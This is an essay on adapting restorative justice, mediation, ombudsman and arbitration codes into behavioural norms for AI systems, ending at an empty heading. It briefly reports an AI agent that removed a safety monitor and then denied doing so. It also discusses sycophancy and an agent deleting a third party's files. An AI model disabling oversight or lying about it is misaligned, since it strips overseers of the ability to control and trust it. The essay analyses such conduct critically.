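# Restorative justice and alternative dispute resolution as sources of behavioural norms for AI

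## What are restorative justice and alternative dispute resolution, and when would an AI need their rules?

Restorative justice is a response to wrongdoing in which those harmed and those responsible, if they consent, help decide how to repair the harm. Alternative dispute resolution covers ways of settling disputes outside court, chiefly mediation and arbitration. A related role is the ombudsman, an independent person or office that receives complaints about an organisation. Practitioners in these fields have spent decades writing down what a wrongdoer owes, how far a go-between may push the parties, and who makes the final decision. AI developers now face similar questions because their systems carry out tasks, advise people about their relatives and colleagues, and take instructions from several people at once.

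An AI meets harm or dispute in one of three positions. In the first, the AI itself may have caused the harm. Suppose a man asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent deletes the only copy of his flatmate's tax records. The flatmate is the harmed person (anyone who has suffered the harm), even though she has never used the AI. Who owes her repair is less clear. The agent may be able to recover the files, but it has no money of its own. The responsible party (the person or organisation that owes the repair) could be the man who gave the instruction, the operator (the business that deployed the agent and set its task) or the provider (the company that makes the underlying model).

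An AI may also advise one party to a quarrel. For example, a woman might write that her brother has borrowed money from their mother again, and ask for help writing a message that tells him exactly what she thinks of him. The AI has only her account, and the brother cannot correct it. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or approve of its user more than the facts warrant, can here hurt someone outside the conversation.

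An AI may also have to deal with users who disagree. For example, two housemates add an AI to their group chat and ask how to split the heating bill, when one works from home and the other is out all day. Or two managers give the same scheduling agent conflicting instructions about the only free meeting room. The housemates can take the AI's help and still settle the bill themselves, but the scheduling agent has to decide what to do about the room, even if it only leaves it empty and tells both managers why.

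### Restorative justice

Modern restorative justice developed in the 1970s. In 1977 the criminologist Nils Christie argued that conflicts should be given back to the people who had suffered or done the harm. From 1978 Howard Zehr, a criminologist from a Mennonite family, directed the first victim-offender reconciliation programme in the United States, in Elkhart, Indiana. Zehr has acknowledged that restorative justice draws heavily on much older practices, above all those of the First Nations of North America and the Maori of New Zealand.

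Zehr's book *Changing Lenses* (1990) gave the movement one of its first theories, much of which consists of questions to ask after a harm. A criminal court asks which law somebody broke, who broke it and what that person deserves. Zehr asks who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. He then asks what caused the harm, who else has a stake and how those people can take part in putting things right. In the case of the deleted tax records, probably nobody has committed a crime, so the court's questions have no useful answer. Zehr's questions do, because the flatmate has lost her records, she needs them back before the filing date, and somebody has to recover them.

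In practice, restorative justice is usually a conversation between the victim and the offender, sometimes joined by their families and supporters, or held as a circle that includes members of the wider community. The definition closest to current practice comes from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. Its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)8 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018) describes a process in which both sides freely consent to take an active part, with the help of a trained and impartial third party. This facilitator prepares each side beforehand and then runs the meeting. The Council of Europe also counts indirect dialogue, so the two sides need not be in the same room. Either side may withdraw at any time. The facilitator may stop the process to keep someone safe but cannot impose an outcome. If the parties reach no agreement, the case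 goes back to the ordinary criminal process.

A restorative meeting can be voluntary partly because the case can still go to a prosecutor and a court. A user who has talked through a harm with an AI without resolving it has no such fallback unless the operator or the provider has built one.

### Ombudsmen, mediators and arbitrators

The word "ombudsman" covers two different jobs. A public ombudsman investigates complaints against the authorities. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2019) described the task as protecting individuals against maladministration and human rights violations, and noted that the office has no standard model. Typically the ombudsman obtains the files, questions the officials, and reports on what went wrong. The report may recommend a remedy, which means doing something for the harmed person beyond words, such as correcting a decision, restoring a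 benefit, or making a payment. In most systems the ombudsman cannot order the authority to comply and relies on publicity and the standing of the office.

An organisational ombudsman works inside a company, university or agency and helps people there informally. An employee who thinks a manager is treating her unfairly can talk the matter over in confidence, hear her options, and decide for herself whether to act. The ombudsman does not formally investigate or issue a ruling. Of the human roles considered here, this is the closest to an AI advising one party to a quarrel, because the ombudsman also starts with one person's account and leaves the next step to that person. One difference is that the ombudsman can often speak to the manager as well, if the employee agrees.

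In mediation, a third party helps people reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. The mediator may see the parties together or in separate rooms, carry offers between them, and test whether a demand is realistic. Two principles govern the work. Self-determination means that the parties decide whether and how to settle. Impartiality means that the mediator treats the parties alike and has no stake in which of them prevails.

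In arbitration, the parties agree to have a third party decide their dispute, often in a contract clause written years before the dispute arises. The arbitrator hears evidence and argument from both sides and issues a binding decision, called an award. Courts will generally enforce the award and will set it aside only on narrow grounds.

| Practice | Who decides the outcome | Is taking part voluntary? | What the third party may do |
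|---|---|---|---|
| Restorative justice | The harmed person and the responsible party, by agreement | Yes, and either may withdraw at any time | Prepare both sides, run the meeting, stop it if someone is at risk |
| Public ombudsman | The ombudsman makes the finding; the authority usually decides whether to act on it | For the person complaining, yes; the authority normally has to answer | Investigate, report, recommend a remedy |
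| Organisational ombudsman | The person who asked for help, and whoever they then approach | Yes | Listen, explain options, raise a concern informally |
| Mediation | The parties | Usually; a court may send parties to mediation but cannot make them settle | Help the parties talk and bargain |
| Arbitration | The arbitrator | Yes when the parties agree to arbitrate; afterwards neither can leave alone | Hear both sides and give a binding decision |

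Mediation and restorative meetings depend on each party's continuing consent, and a party can end the process by going silent or leaving. In arbitration, a party consents once, and that agreement gives the arbitrator authority over them. If the scheduling agent sides with one of its two managers, it is acting more like an arbitrator than a mediator, and it is fair to ask when either manager agreed to that.

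The practices also differ in what they treat as the subject of the dispute. The criminologist John Braithwaite has written that restorative justice and the dispute resolution attached to courts could hardly be further apart in philosophy, because court-attached processes keep to the legally relevant issues while restorative justice also addresses the underlying relationships. This contrast fits arbitration best, and many mediators would object to it, since they also ask what lies behind a demand. But an adviser in the quarrel over the mother's money would still face a choice between helping the sister propose repayment terms and asking what the borrowing has done to the three of them.

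### The written codes

Each practice has at least one leading written code, and none of the six described below is law by its own force.

The worldwide text on restorative justice is *Basic principles on the use of restorative justice programmes in criminal matters* (2002), usually known as the UN Basic Principles. In the resolution, adopted without a vote, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) only "takes note" of the principles and "encourages" member states to draw on them. The Council of Europe's 2018 text is more detailed and, as a recommendation to governments, has much the same standing. In *International Instruments*, the European Forum for Restorative Justice (EFRJ) calls the 2018 text the most advanced international instrument in the field, but limited because it is not binding. The EU's Victims' Directive is binding, but the EFRJ points out that it covers the rights of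 victims and does not address offenders.

Both restorative texts concern crime, and ECOSOC advises using a restorative process only where there is enough evidence to charge the offender. Schools have long used restorative methods for wrongs that would never reach a prosecutor, so the practice is broader than its main codes. Still, applying these codes to a deleted folder means extending them by analogy.

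Public ombudsmen have the Venice Principles, the short name for the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019). The Venice Commission advises Council of Europe members on constitutional law. The principles are not a treaty, but the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers has endorsed them and the UN General Assembly has acknowledged them in a resolution. In May 2026 the ombudsmen's worldwide association added an ethics guide that mentions AI directly. According to *International Ombudsman Institute Adopts Ethical Principles Guide* (2026), the guide insists that technology should support human judgment, not replace it. This warns against using an AI as an ombudsman, but it does not rule out an AI behaving as an ombudsman would when a user brings it a complaint.

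Organisational ombudsmen follow the standards of their professional body, the International Ombuds Association. Its *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) describes the role as independent, impartial, informal and confidential. The association overhauled the standards in 2022 and set out a further review in *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics* (2026). It published final proposed revisions in June 2026 for a last round of comment from members. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges every US state to pass an Organizational Ombuds Practices Act, which would give the confidentiality of conversations with ombudsmen a basis in statute.

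American mediators have the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution revised together in 2005. The standards have legal force only where a court or regulator adopts them. The leading arbitration text, the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, comes closest to law because it is a draft statute for legislatures to enact. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in 1985 and amended it in 2006, and more than 80 states have based legislation on it.

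### How a written norm reaches a model

Such a rule can reach an AI in several ways. Providers publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to such documents, describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its models toward the behaviour in its own document, the Model Spec, and then evaluates them against it. Once a model is in use, operators and users add instructions, and what OpenAI calls the chain of command determines which instruction prevails when they conflict. A mediator's rule could therefore enter as a sentence in the provider's document, as a standard for judging answers during training, or as a few lines that an operator writes for one product, and the last of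 these is by far the easiest to try.

OpenAI's revision of October 2026 makes the first route easier to imagine. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI regrouped the document's guidance under five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A mediators' code is a professional norm, so a model that had learned this value would have some reason to heed the code when mediating. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from OpenAI that is similar to the sister's message, in which a user might later regret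 sending an angry email. The model may raise the point but must not treat its guess about the user's second thoughts as the user's decision.

Writing down a norm does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. On OpenAI's own test suite, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but these figures predate its GPT-6 models. The suite covers the whole Spec with few examples, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model behaves after it has deleted someone's files.

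The rank of a borrowed rule matters too. OpenAI reserves its hard rules mostly for prohibitions, on matters such as catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Nearly everything else is a default that operators or users can change. A norm such as "tell the harmed person what happened" would presumably be a default, and the operator who could switch it off may also be the party that owes the remedy. Mowshowitz notes with regret that, in the October revision, OpenAI lowered the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the highest level of authority to the user's level, although the change may make little practical difference. The man with the full drive can now set that principle aside by explicit instruction, and the flatmate whose records are affected has no authority in the chain of command to object.

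## Why should rules made for human disputes carry weight for an AI?

Developers have good reasons to borrow rules that mediators, facilitators and ombudsmen wrote for one another. The rules have been used for a long time, they appeal to people who disagree about much else, and an AI now often does a similar job. However, no professional body can expel an AI for ignoring them, and a developer could instead write new rules, or tell the model to be fair and leave the rest to its judgment. None of the reasons for borrowing supports copying a whole code.

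### Long use

People who run mediations and restorative meetings often see the same problems. One party agrees to anything to get out of the room, or an uncle who came to lend support takes over the conversation. Many clauses in the codes address such cases, and the professional bodies keep revising them. A developer who writes rules from scratch has none of this experience. An instruction to "be fair to both sides" does not settle whether the model should hear them separately, or what it should do when one of them wants to stop.

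But a rule can also last because nobody discovers its faults. Most mediation is private, and a person who settles for too little may never learn what a court would have awarded. Even the field's basic principles remain in dispute. Mamo (2023), in *Unsettling the Self*, argues that a settlement can fail to advance the parties' self-determination even when both chose mediation and neither was coerced into settling. Such a settlement may still be good. Mamo thinks one can tell whether the parties determined it only by looking closely at how the mediator's methods affected the goals they chose and the way they dealt with each other. The same question applies when an AI rewrites an angry demand as a polite request.

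Mediators have also long disagreed about how responsible they are for the result. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind argued that mediators of environmental disputes should answer for the fairness of the agreements they help reach, including any gains the parties missed, the effects on outsiders and the precedents set. *Mediation Theory and Practice* (1981), a reply in the same law review, contrasts the traditional neutral mediator with the one Susskind endorsed, who has "clout" and a public commitment to a particular outcome. A developer who wants to copy mediators' approach to unfair settlements therefore has to choose between these views.

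Long use is a good reason to consult a rule before inventing a new one, but it does not show that the rule is right. Where researchers have tested a practice, their results should count for more than its age. Researchers have tested restorative conferences most thoroughly.

### Trials of restorative conferencing

In a restorative conference, the offender and victim meet face to face, with supporters of both sides present. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) combined ten randomised trials from Canberra, Indianapolis and three parts of England, with 1,879 offenders in all. In each trial, the offender and victim first agreed to meet if selected, and their case was then randomly assigned to a conference or the usual handling. The analysis kept every case in its assigned group, including the 8% to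 32% of conference cases, depending on the trial, in which no conference took place.

Over the following two years, offenders in the conference groups had fewer new convictions (in Indianapolis, fewer arrests). The average difference was small, at 0.155 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). The conference group did better in nine of the ten trials, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. The differences for victims were larger.

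| What victims reported | Conference group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the handling of the case (Canberra) | 60% | 46% |
| Satisfied with what the justice system did (England, seven trials) | 72% | 60% |
| Found the process fair (England, seven trials) | 73% | 61% |
| Satisfied with the handling of the case (Indianapolis) | 92% | 68% |
| Expected the offender to do it to them again (Canberra) | 5% | 18% |
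| Would harm the offender if they had the chance (Canberra, violent crime) | 9% | 45% |

The figures for victims are less reliable than those for offenders because many victims were not interviewed. Response rates in the English comparison groups ranged from 42% to 64%. The reviewers had also worked on the trials. Sherman wrote the initial designs for all ten, and the same trainer taught the facilitators in every one. This raises a suspicion of bias, but the eight trials that outsiders evaluated gave better results than the two that Strang and colleagues evaluated themselves. The College of Policing's *Restorative justice conferencing*, an appraisal for British police, found the review systematic but noted that it did not account for publication bias, the tendency of studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished.

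The average also obscures a serious failure. In the Canberra trial on property crime by juveniles, many of the offenders were Aboriginal, and Strang and colleagues describe the effect of conferencing on these offenders as "extremely toxic". The before-and-after difference in their reoffending rose by more than 200%. A procedure that works well on average can harm people it wasn't designed for, and a provider that builds one procedure into a model used in every country should expect some such cases.

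Other reviews are more cautious about the effects of restorative justice on crime but broadly agree about its effects on victims. Livingstone, Macdonald and Carr (2013), in *Restorative justice conferencing for reducing recidivism in young offenders*, found too little high-quality evidence to say whether conferences reduce reoffending, and thought the benefits might be clearer for victims. Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people*, used 46 impact evaluations of programmes for people aged 10 to 25 to estimate that reoffending fell by 12% among those a programme was meant to reach and by 15% among those who took part. They had low confidence in both figures. In many of the evaluations, young people in the restorative programme also avoided prosecution, which by itself tends to reduce reoffending. A 2023 Canadian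 meta-analysis of 27 studies, summarised in the John Howard Society of Canada's *Research shows modest advantages for restorative justice*, found higher satisfaction than with ordinary criminal justice but few other firm results.

### The problem of volunteers

Restorative justice depends on consent, so its participants are volunteers. In weak studies, researchers compare people who accepted a conference with people who refused one, but those who accepted may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices*, an early meta-analysis, warned that this self-selection lowered confidence in its own favourable results. The ten trials avoid this error because both groups had volunteered, but their results apply only to pairs of people who are willing to meet. Strang and colleagues accept this limit because they consider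 a conference without consent unethical.

Their rule on consent also excluded two trials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where researchers assigned cases before asking for consent. More than half of the cases assigned to a conference there never had one, and reoffending after a year was no lower. Including these trials would probably have made the average less favourable.

*Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2024) reports a trial that addresses part of the problem. Prosecutors in San Francisco selected 143 people aged 13 to 17 whom they were about to charge with felonies such as burglary or assault. Random assignment sent 99 to a programme called Make-it-Right and 44 to ordinary prosecution, before anyone had asked them whether they would take part. Of the 99, 81% enrolled and 53% finished. Within six months, police had rearrested 43% of the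 comparison group. The rate was 19 percentage points lower for the whole Make-it-Right group, including those who refused or dropped out. The gap was 18 points after a year, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 27 points after four years.

These effects are large, but the trial was small. Prosecutors had already excluded gang members, anyone who had used a weapon and anyone who had seriously injured the victim. Young people who completed the programme were also not charged, so the trial cannot separate the effect of meeting the victim from the effect of not being prosecuted. The programme was also intensive, with a coordinator spending about five hours preparing the young person and two or three more with the victim and the young person's family. The conference lasted about two hours, and a case worker then met the young person weekly to check progress on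 the agreement. In Bethlehem, police officers ran the conferences, which lasted 43 minutes on average.

These trials tested a whole procedure, with preparation, a meeting, follow-up and often a court in the background, rather than the advice to "ask what would repair the harm". Strang and colleagues warn that their results do not support the quick settlements that police arrange at the scene of an incident, and a two-minute exchange with a chatbot resembles a conference even less. The reoffending results also concern human offenders. One explanation for them is that offenders come to feel for the person they have hurt, and we shouldn't assume that an AI agent that has deleted someone's files will change its later behaviour in that way. The results apply more directly to the man who instructed the agent. The results for victims may apply more widely, because the harmed person is human in either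 case, but the victims in these trials usually met the person who had hurt them face to face.

Victims who expected a conference and never got one were among the most dissatisfied. This finding carries over easily to AI. If an AI tells the flatmate that somebody will recover her tax records but can't make this happen, it may leave her worse off than if it had offered nothing.

### Fair procedure and being heard

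Suppose the housemates with the heating bill disagree about what fairness means. One thinks each should pay for what they use, and the other thinks people who share a home should share its costs. Facts about the heating cannot settle this disagreement. The housemates might still agree that each should have a say, that the go-between should favour neither, and that nobody has to pay a share they have not accepted. The rules of dispute resolution are largely of this kind, and they let people reach a result without first agreeing on values.

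Some AI researchers have reached a similar position by a different argument. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a form of contractualism, the view that the right rules are those people would accept under fair conditions. They reject the idea that an AI serving many people should add up their preferences and maximise the total. They argue that people cannot agree on a single scale for ranking outcomes but can often agree on norms.

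One objection is that the people an AI affects never agreed to the mediators' code. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow an AI to follow norms that people would agree to if they bargained, since they can't actually negotiate everything. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) adds that an AI with limited time and information needs approximations to such an agreement that are easier to work out. An established code seems a good candidate because people on both sides of real disputes have lived with it. Hypothetical consent is still weaker than actual consent, so it may be enough for a rule that lets everyone speak but is a poor basis for a binding decision.

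Experiments also suggest that people care about procedure apart from the result. In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker put students through simulated disputes. Under one procedure each side's advocate presented its case, and under another the decision-maker ran the inquiry. They reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975) that participants tended to find the first procedure fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want control over how their case is presented because it improves the chance of a just result.

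Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested that explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave students a task with a target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only after it was final, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

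This supports a rule that an AI should hear both sides before it suggests anything, but it also shows how the rule could be misused. A language model can easily restate a complaint fluently and with apparent sympathy. If people feel fairly treated even when their words had no effect, an operator could use the model to make them content with a decision already made. Satisfaction ratings would not reveal this and might even encourage it.

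In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller gives a stricter account of what being heard requires. He defines adjudication, the work of judges and arbitrators, by each affected party's guaranteed opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. That opportunity is worth nothing if the decision need not be based on reasons, and Fuller calls such a proceeding a farce. An AI that decides between two people should therefore be able to show how it assessed each person's argument, not just acknowledge their feelings.

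### Roles, and the powers behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that an AI should follow the standards that suit its social role. They think developers already work this way to some extent, since people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether it is what they personally want. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant also respects people outside the conversation, and might dissuade a user who wants to hurt somebody out of anger. On this view, an AI asked to help two housemates reach an agreement has taken on something like a mediator's role, so mediators' standards are a natural source of norms for it.

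Fuller derives a court's duties from the parties' right to argue their case. If a decision is to rest on proofs and arguments from both sides, someone has to hear them without favouring one side in advance. A similar job title is a poor guide to which duties apply. Fuller points out that a judge of livestock at an agricultural fair also has to be impartial, yet owes the owner of a losing cow no chance to argue. Fuller's reasoning does not depend on the decision-maker being human, so it applies to an AI exactly where people have a right to influence its decision by argument.

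Fuller gave a different account of mediation in a separate 1971 article, written when mediators worked mostly between unions and employers. According to *Lon Fuller’s Influence on the Debate over Mediator Orientations*, he held that a mediator helps the parties create their own norms. An arbitrator applies a standard and owes the parties reasons for the result, but a mediator need not defend the terms on general grounds, because the parties' acceptance supports them. Unions and employers have to keep dealing with each other, so this account fits housemates better than strangers who will never meet again.

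Fuller also thought that some problems, which he called polycentric, do not suit adjudication and can be solved only by management or agreement. For example, a Mrs Timken left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying who should get which. Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it gets the Renoir, so every choice affects all the others, and there is no single issue for the two sides to argue about. Two managers who want the same room at ten o'clock can each make a case to a scheduling agent. But if the agent is allocating forty rooms among a hundred teams for a week, a hearing for each team would be mostly a formality, and an arbitrator's rules would not suit the task.

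People who aren't mediators also use mediation skills. *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (2012) gives the example of a department chair whose two colleagues loathe each other. The chair may use a mediator's skills with them without claiming to be a mediator. Most AI help in quarrels probably resembles this. An AI takes on few obligations by borrowing a technique, such as asking what lies behind a demand. But if it presents itself as a neutral go-between, people will rely on its neutrality and may say things they would otherwise withhold, so it should also accept a mediator's duties.

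A harder objection is that a role's duties presuppose certain powers and a way to hold whoever fills the role to account. The coordinator in San Francisco could meet a young person several times, judge whether a face-to-face meeting with the victim would be safe, and send the case back to the prosecutor if not. An AI in a group chat often cannot tell who is typing. A party who feels wronged by a mediator can usually complain to the court or organisation that supplied the mediator, but few people would know where to complain about an AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this point. They say that when an AI exercises power over people, its standards must be legitimate as well as fair, which requires institutions that training cannot supply.

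The best reply is to consider each duty separately. Some duties require hardly any power, such as not misreporting to one housemate what the other said. Others can pass to the operator or the provider, which can keep records and receive complaints. If a duty requires a power that nobody in the arrangement has, the AI should not take on the role that comes with that duty.

Codes also serve the people who write them. A mediator who takes no responsibility for the terms of a settlement leaves the parties free to choose, but is also harder to blame when the terms are bad. Confidentiality encourages the parties to speak openly, but it also hides poor mediation. Critics of informal settlement take this suspicion much further. The clauses may still help the parties, but a developer should ask what each one does for them and leave out any that protect only the practitioner.

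### Moving a rule across

These objections suggest a method for deciding whether an AI should follow a given rule. It has four steps:

1. State the clause as the code has it.
2. State what the clause achieves for the parties.
3. State the human conditions on which it relies.
4. Keep the clause, change it or drop it, according to whether those conditions hold for the AI.

A mediator's duty to disclose conflicts of interest is a useful test, because an AI seems at first to have no interests to disclose. Under the American mediators' Model Standards, a conflict may come from involvement in the subject of the dispute or from any past or present relationship with a participant, personal or professional. Mediators must make reasonable inquiries and disclose, as soon as practicable, any known conflict that could raise a question about their impartiality. They may then continue if all parties agree.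 If the conflict might reasonably seem to undermine the integrity of the mediation, they must withdraw even if the parties agree to continue. Afterwards, they must not start a new relationship with a participant that would cast doubt on the mediation.

The clause gives each party a chance to object before revealing anything or moving towards a settlement. It also lets a mediator with a slight connection continue, which matters in a small town where everybody knows them.

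The code relies on assumptions about human mediators that are easy to overlook. It assumes that mediators can discover their own interests by thinking about their clients, investments and friends, and that conflicts of interest are exceptional, so disclosing one gives the parties useful information. It also assumes that the parties can find another mediator, and that a mediator who hides a conflict has a reputation to lose.

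An AI meets these conditions only in part. It has no relatives or investments, but it may run on an app owned by the landlord, who wants the tenants to stop asking about the boiler. Or one housemate may have spent a month privately asking the same AI how to make the other pay half. If the AI remembers any of those conversations, it resembles a mediator who used to advise one of the parties. It may also be unaware of its provider's or operator's commercial ties, and it cannot discover them by reflection.

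| Part of the duty | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inquire into possible conflicts | Change. The operator tells the model about any stake it has, and the model checks its instructions and its memory of the parties | The model cannot inspect contracts or accounts |
| Consider ties of family and friendship | Drop | It has none |
| Disclose known conflicts before starting | Keep | The parties cannot object to something they do not know about |
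| Continue if everyone agrees | Keep for slight conflicts | The parties can judge these for themselves |
| Withdraw from serious conflicts, even if everyone agrees | Keep, and count it as serious whenever the operator is a party to the dispute | The AI works under the operator's instructions |
| Avoid new relationships that cast doubt on the mediation | Change. The AI does not use what one party said in confidence when it later advises the other | Both parties will probably go on using the same AI |

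If the AI tells both housemates that it has been advising one of them, it may reveal something she wanted to keep private. A human mediator in this position has to get her permission or decline the case, and the AI can do the same. It can tell her privately that it will mediate only if the other housemate knows about the earlier advice. If she refuses, it can decline to mediate without giving the reason.

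The clause does not cover every kind of partiality. A model may favour whoever writes more or complains first, even if it has no stake in who wins. Warning the housemates that it might be biased would not help them, because they would not know which of them it favoured. Developers have to find this tendency by testing the model and reduce it in training.

The resulting instruction might read: "Before you help people settle a dispute, tell all of them about any reason you know of for you or your operator to favour one side. If you cannot disclose this without breaking a confidence, or if your operator is a party to the dispute, do not act as a neutral go-between." The landlord's app could still answer questions about the heating, so long as it made clear whom it worked for. But the landlord is also the operator, so the disclosure rule would protect the tenants only if the provider ranked it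 above the operator's instructions.

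## What should an AI do after it has harmed someone?

The restorative codes describe a meeting between people who have prepared for it, and an AI that has deleted someone's tax records cannot attend one as an offender would. Many of the clauses are still useful. Under Rule 8 of the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)8* (2018), a practice can keep closely to restorative principles without any dialogue between victim and offender. Developers can therefore adapt the clauses for AI one at a time, as with the mediators' duty to disclose conflicts of interest.

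### The restorative process

Under principle 8 of the UN Basic Principles and rule 30 of the Council of Europe's text, both sides should normally accept the basic facts of the case before a restorative process starts. Otherwise the victim could end up having to prove what happened to her. Both texts also forbid using the offender's participation as evidence of guilt in later legal proceedings. Without that protection, many offenders would have good reason not to take part.

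The facilitator prepares each side, usually in separate conversations, and must explain the parties' rights, the process, the possible consequences of taking part and how to complain (rule 25). Preparation can also reveal reasons not to go ahead. ECOSOC asks for attention to power imbalances and cultural differences (principle 9) and to the parties' safety (principle 10).

Consent comes after preparation because people cannot agree to something that nobody has explained to them. Principle 13 forbids using coercion or unfair means to get either side to take part or accept an outcome. Under rule 26, the process may not go ahead with someone who cannot understand what it means.

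The facilitator makes sure that the parties treat each other with respect and that nobody, including the facilitator, dominates the meeting (rule 46). The discussion is confidential, but the facilitator should report imminent or serious crimes to the authorities (rule 49). The parties may decide that talking was enough (rule 51). If they make an agreement, it should contain only fair, achievable and proportionate actions (rule 50), based as far as possible on their own ideas. The facilitator intervenes in the terms only if the parties ask or if a term is clearly disproportionate, unrealistic or unfair, and must then record the reasons (rule 52).

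Afterwards, somebody has to check that the offender does what he promised. If he doesn't, under principle 17 the matter goes back to the restorative programme or, where national law requires it, to the criminal process.

### Turning the clauses into conduct

An agent that discovers it has caused harm should first stop what it is doing. The restorative codes contain little guidance on this, because a crime is normally over before anyone calls a facilitator. But an agent that has wiped one folder may still have six more to wipe. It should stop at the nearest point where stopping does no further damage, since abandoning a file transfer halfway can lose the files.

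It should then preserve the record, so that people can later agree on the basic facts. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that diagnosing a failure is a first step towards redress, and that people who cannot understand how an automated system works cannot meaningfully contest its decisions. A human offender can usually remember the event a month later, but an agent may retain nothing once its session ends, so it has to save the instruction it received, the commands it ran and the times. It should leave the existing logs alone and avoid tidying up, because emptying the drive's recycle bin would destroy both the evidence and the easiest remedy.

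Next it has to tell people what happened. It can tell the man who gave the instruction and the operator at once. Reaching the flatmate is harder, because she isn't a user and an agent that searches for a stranger's email address may do a second harm. By default it should ask the man to tell her, or use a channel she already shares with it, such as a note where her folder used to be. If the man wants to hide the loss from her, the agent should not help him, for example by writing that the drive malfunctioned. Rule 49 suggests a narrow exception for emergencies. An operator could give the agent a way to warn someone in danger, for instance if the deleted file was a patient's list of allergies.

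The report should be plain: "I permanently deleted the folder 'Tax 2025' at 14:10. I had not checked whether another copy existed. I do not know whether the storage company keeps a backup." An AI's explanation of its own reasons may be wrong, so it should separate what the log shows from its guess about why it acted. Such a report may not amount to an adequate apology. The legal protection in principle 8 does not automatically apply to the report. A lawyer for the flatmate might use it against the operator, so the operator has a motive to keep the agent vague. It is reasonable for the agent to report only facts and let others decide whether anyone was negligent.

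The agent should undo only what it has authority to undo. Restoring the folder from the recycle bin is probably within its task, but logging in to the flatmate's email to find copies is not. Careless repairs can also make things worse, since writing new data to a disk can overwrite files that a specialist might have recovered. Restraint also matters because restorative justice gives the harmed person a say in the repair, and the flatmate may not want an AI to open her tax records at all.

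If the agent cannot restore the records, it should direct her to a person or office that can arrange a remedy, give her a working contact, and promise nothing on their behalf. Somebody should later check whether the records were restored. An agent without lasting memory cannot do this alone, so the operator needs a ticket or reminder that stays open until somebody confirms the result. If the remedy has failed, the case should go back to a person, much as a broken agreement goes back to the programme under principle 17.

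The consent clauses need the most change. Developers and operators largely decide how an AI responds to harm, so the flatmate can learn little from its willingness to take part. Her own consent still matters as much. She may not want to deal with the system that deleted her records, and she should be able to reach a human without talking to it first. The agent also shouldn't press her to accept an apology or to agree that the matter is closed.

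### Who owes what

Even if an agent does all of this, the flatmate may still have no tax records. Recovering them may cost money, which people or companies have to pay. Who legally has to pay depends on the country and the contract, but a sensible starting point is what each party controlled before the harm and what it can do now.

| Party | What it controls | What it owes after a harm |
|---|---|---|
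| The AI | Its own actions and reports | Stop, preserve the record, report the facts, undo what it may, refer the harmed person to someone who can help |
| The user | The instruction, and often access to the people affected | Tell them, help to restore what was lost, and make good any harm from a careless or malicious instruction |
| The operator | The agent's permissions, monitoring and backups | Restrict or shut down the agent, investigate, answer the complaint and arrange the remedy |
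| The provider | The model, its training and its safeguards | Look for a fault in the model, correct it, warn other operators, and contribute to the remedy if the model was at fault |

In the flatmate's case, the user, the operator and the provider may all have contributed to the harm. The user gave a vague instruction about a shared drive. The operator let the agent delete files permanently without asking for confirmation, and the provider may have trained a model that is too quick to treat an unfamiliar folder as clutter. The flatmate should not have to work out each party's share of the responsibility before anyone helps her. The operator is usually the best first contact, because it chose the agent's permissions, holds the logs and can switch the agent off. It can settle with the others afterwards. Someone who runs an agent on his own computer is both user and operator, and has the obligations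 of both.

An AI can confuse this division by accepting all the blame. If it says "This was entirely my fault", the flatmate may conclude that there is nobody else to ask. The statement may also be false, if the operator had switched off the confirmation step to save time. The AI should instead admit what it did and mention any relevant human decision it knows about: "I deleted the folder. My settings let me do this without asking anyone. You can reach the company that runs me at this address." But it should not guess at other people's faults. Blaming the man's vague instruction without mentioning its own settings would also protect the operator.

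### Moral repair

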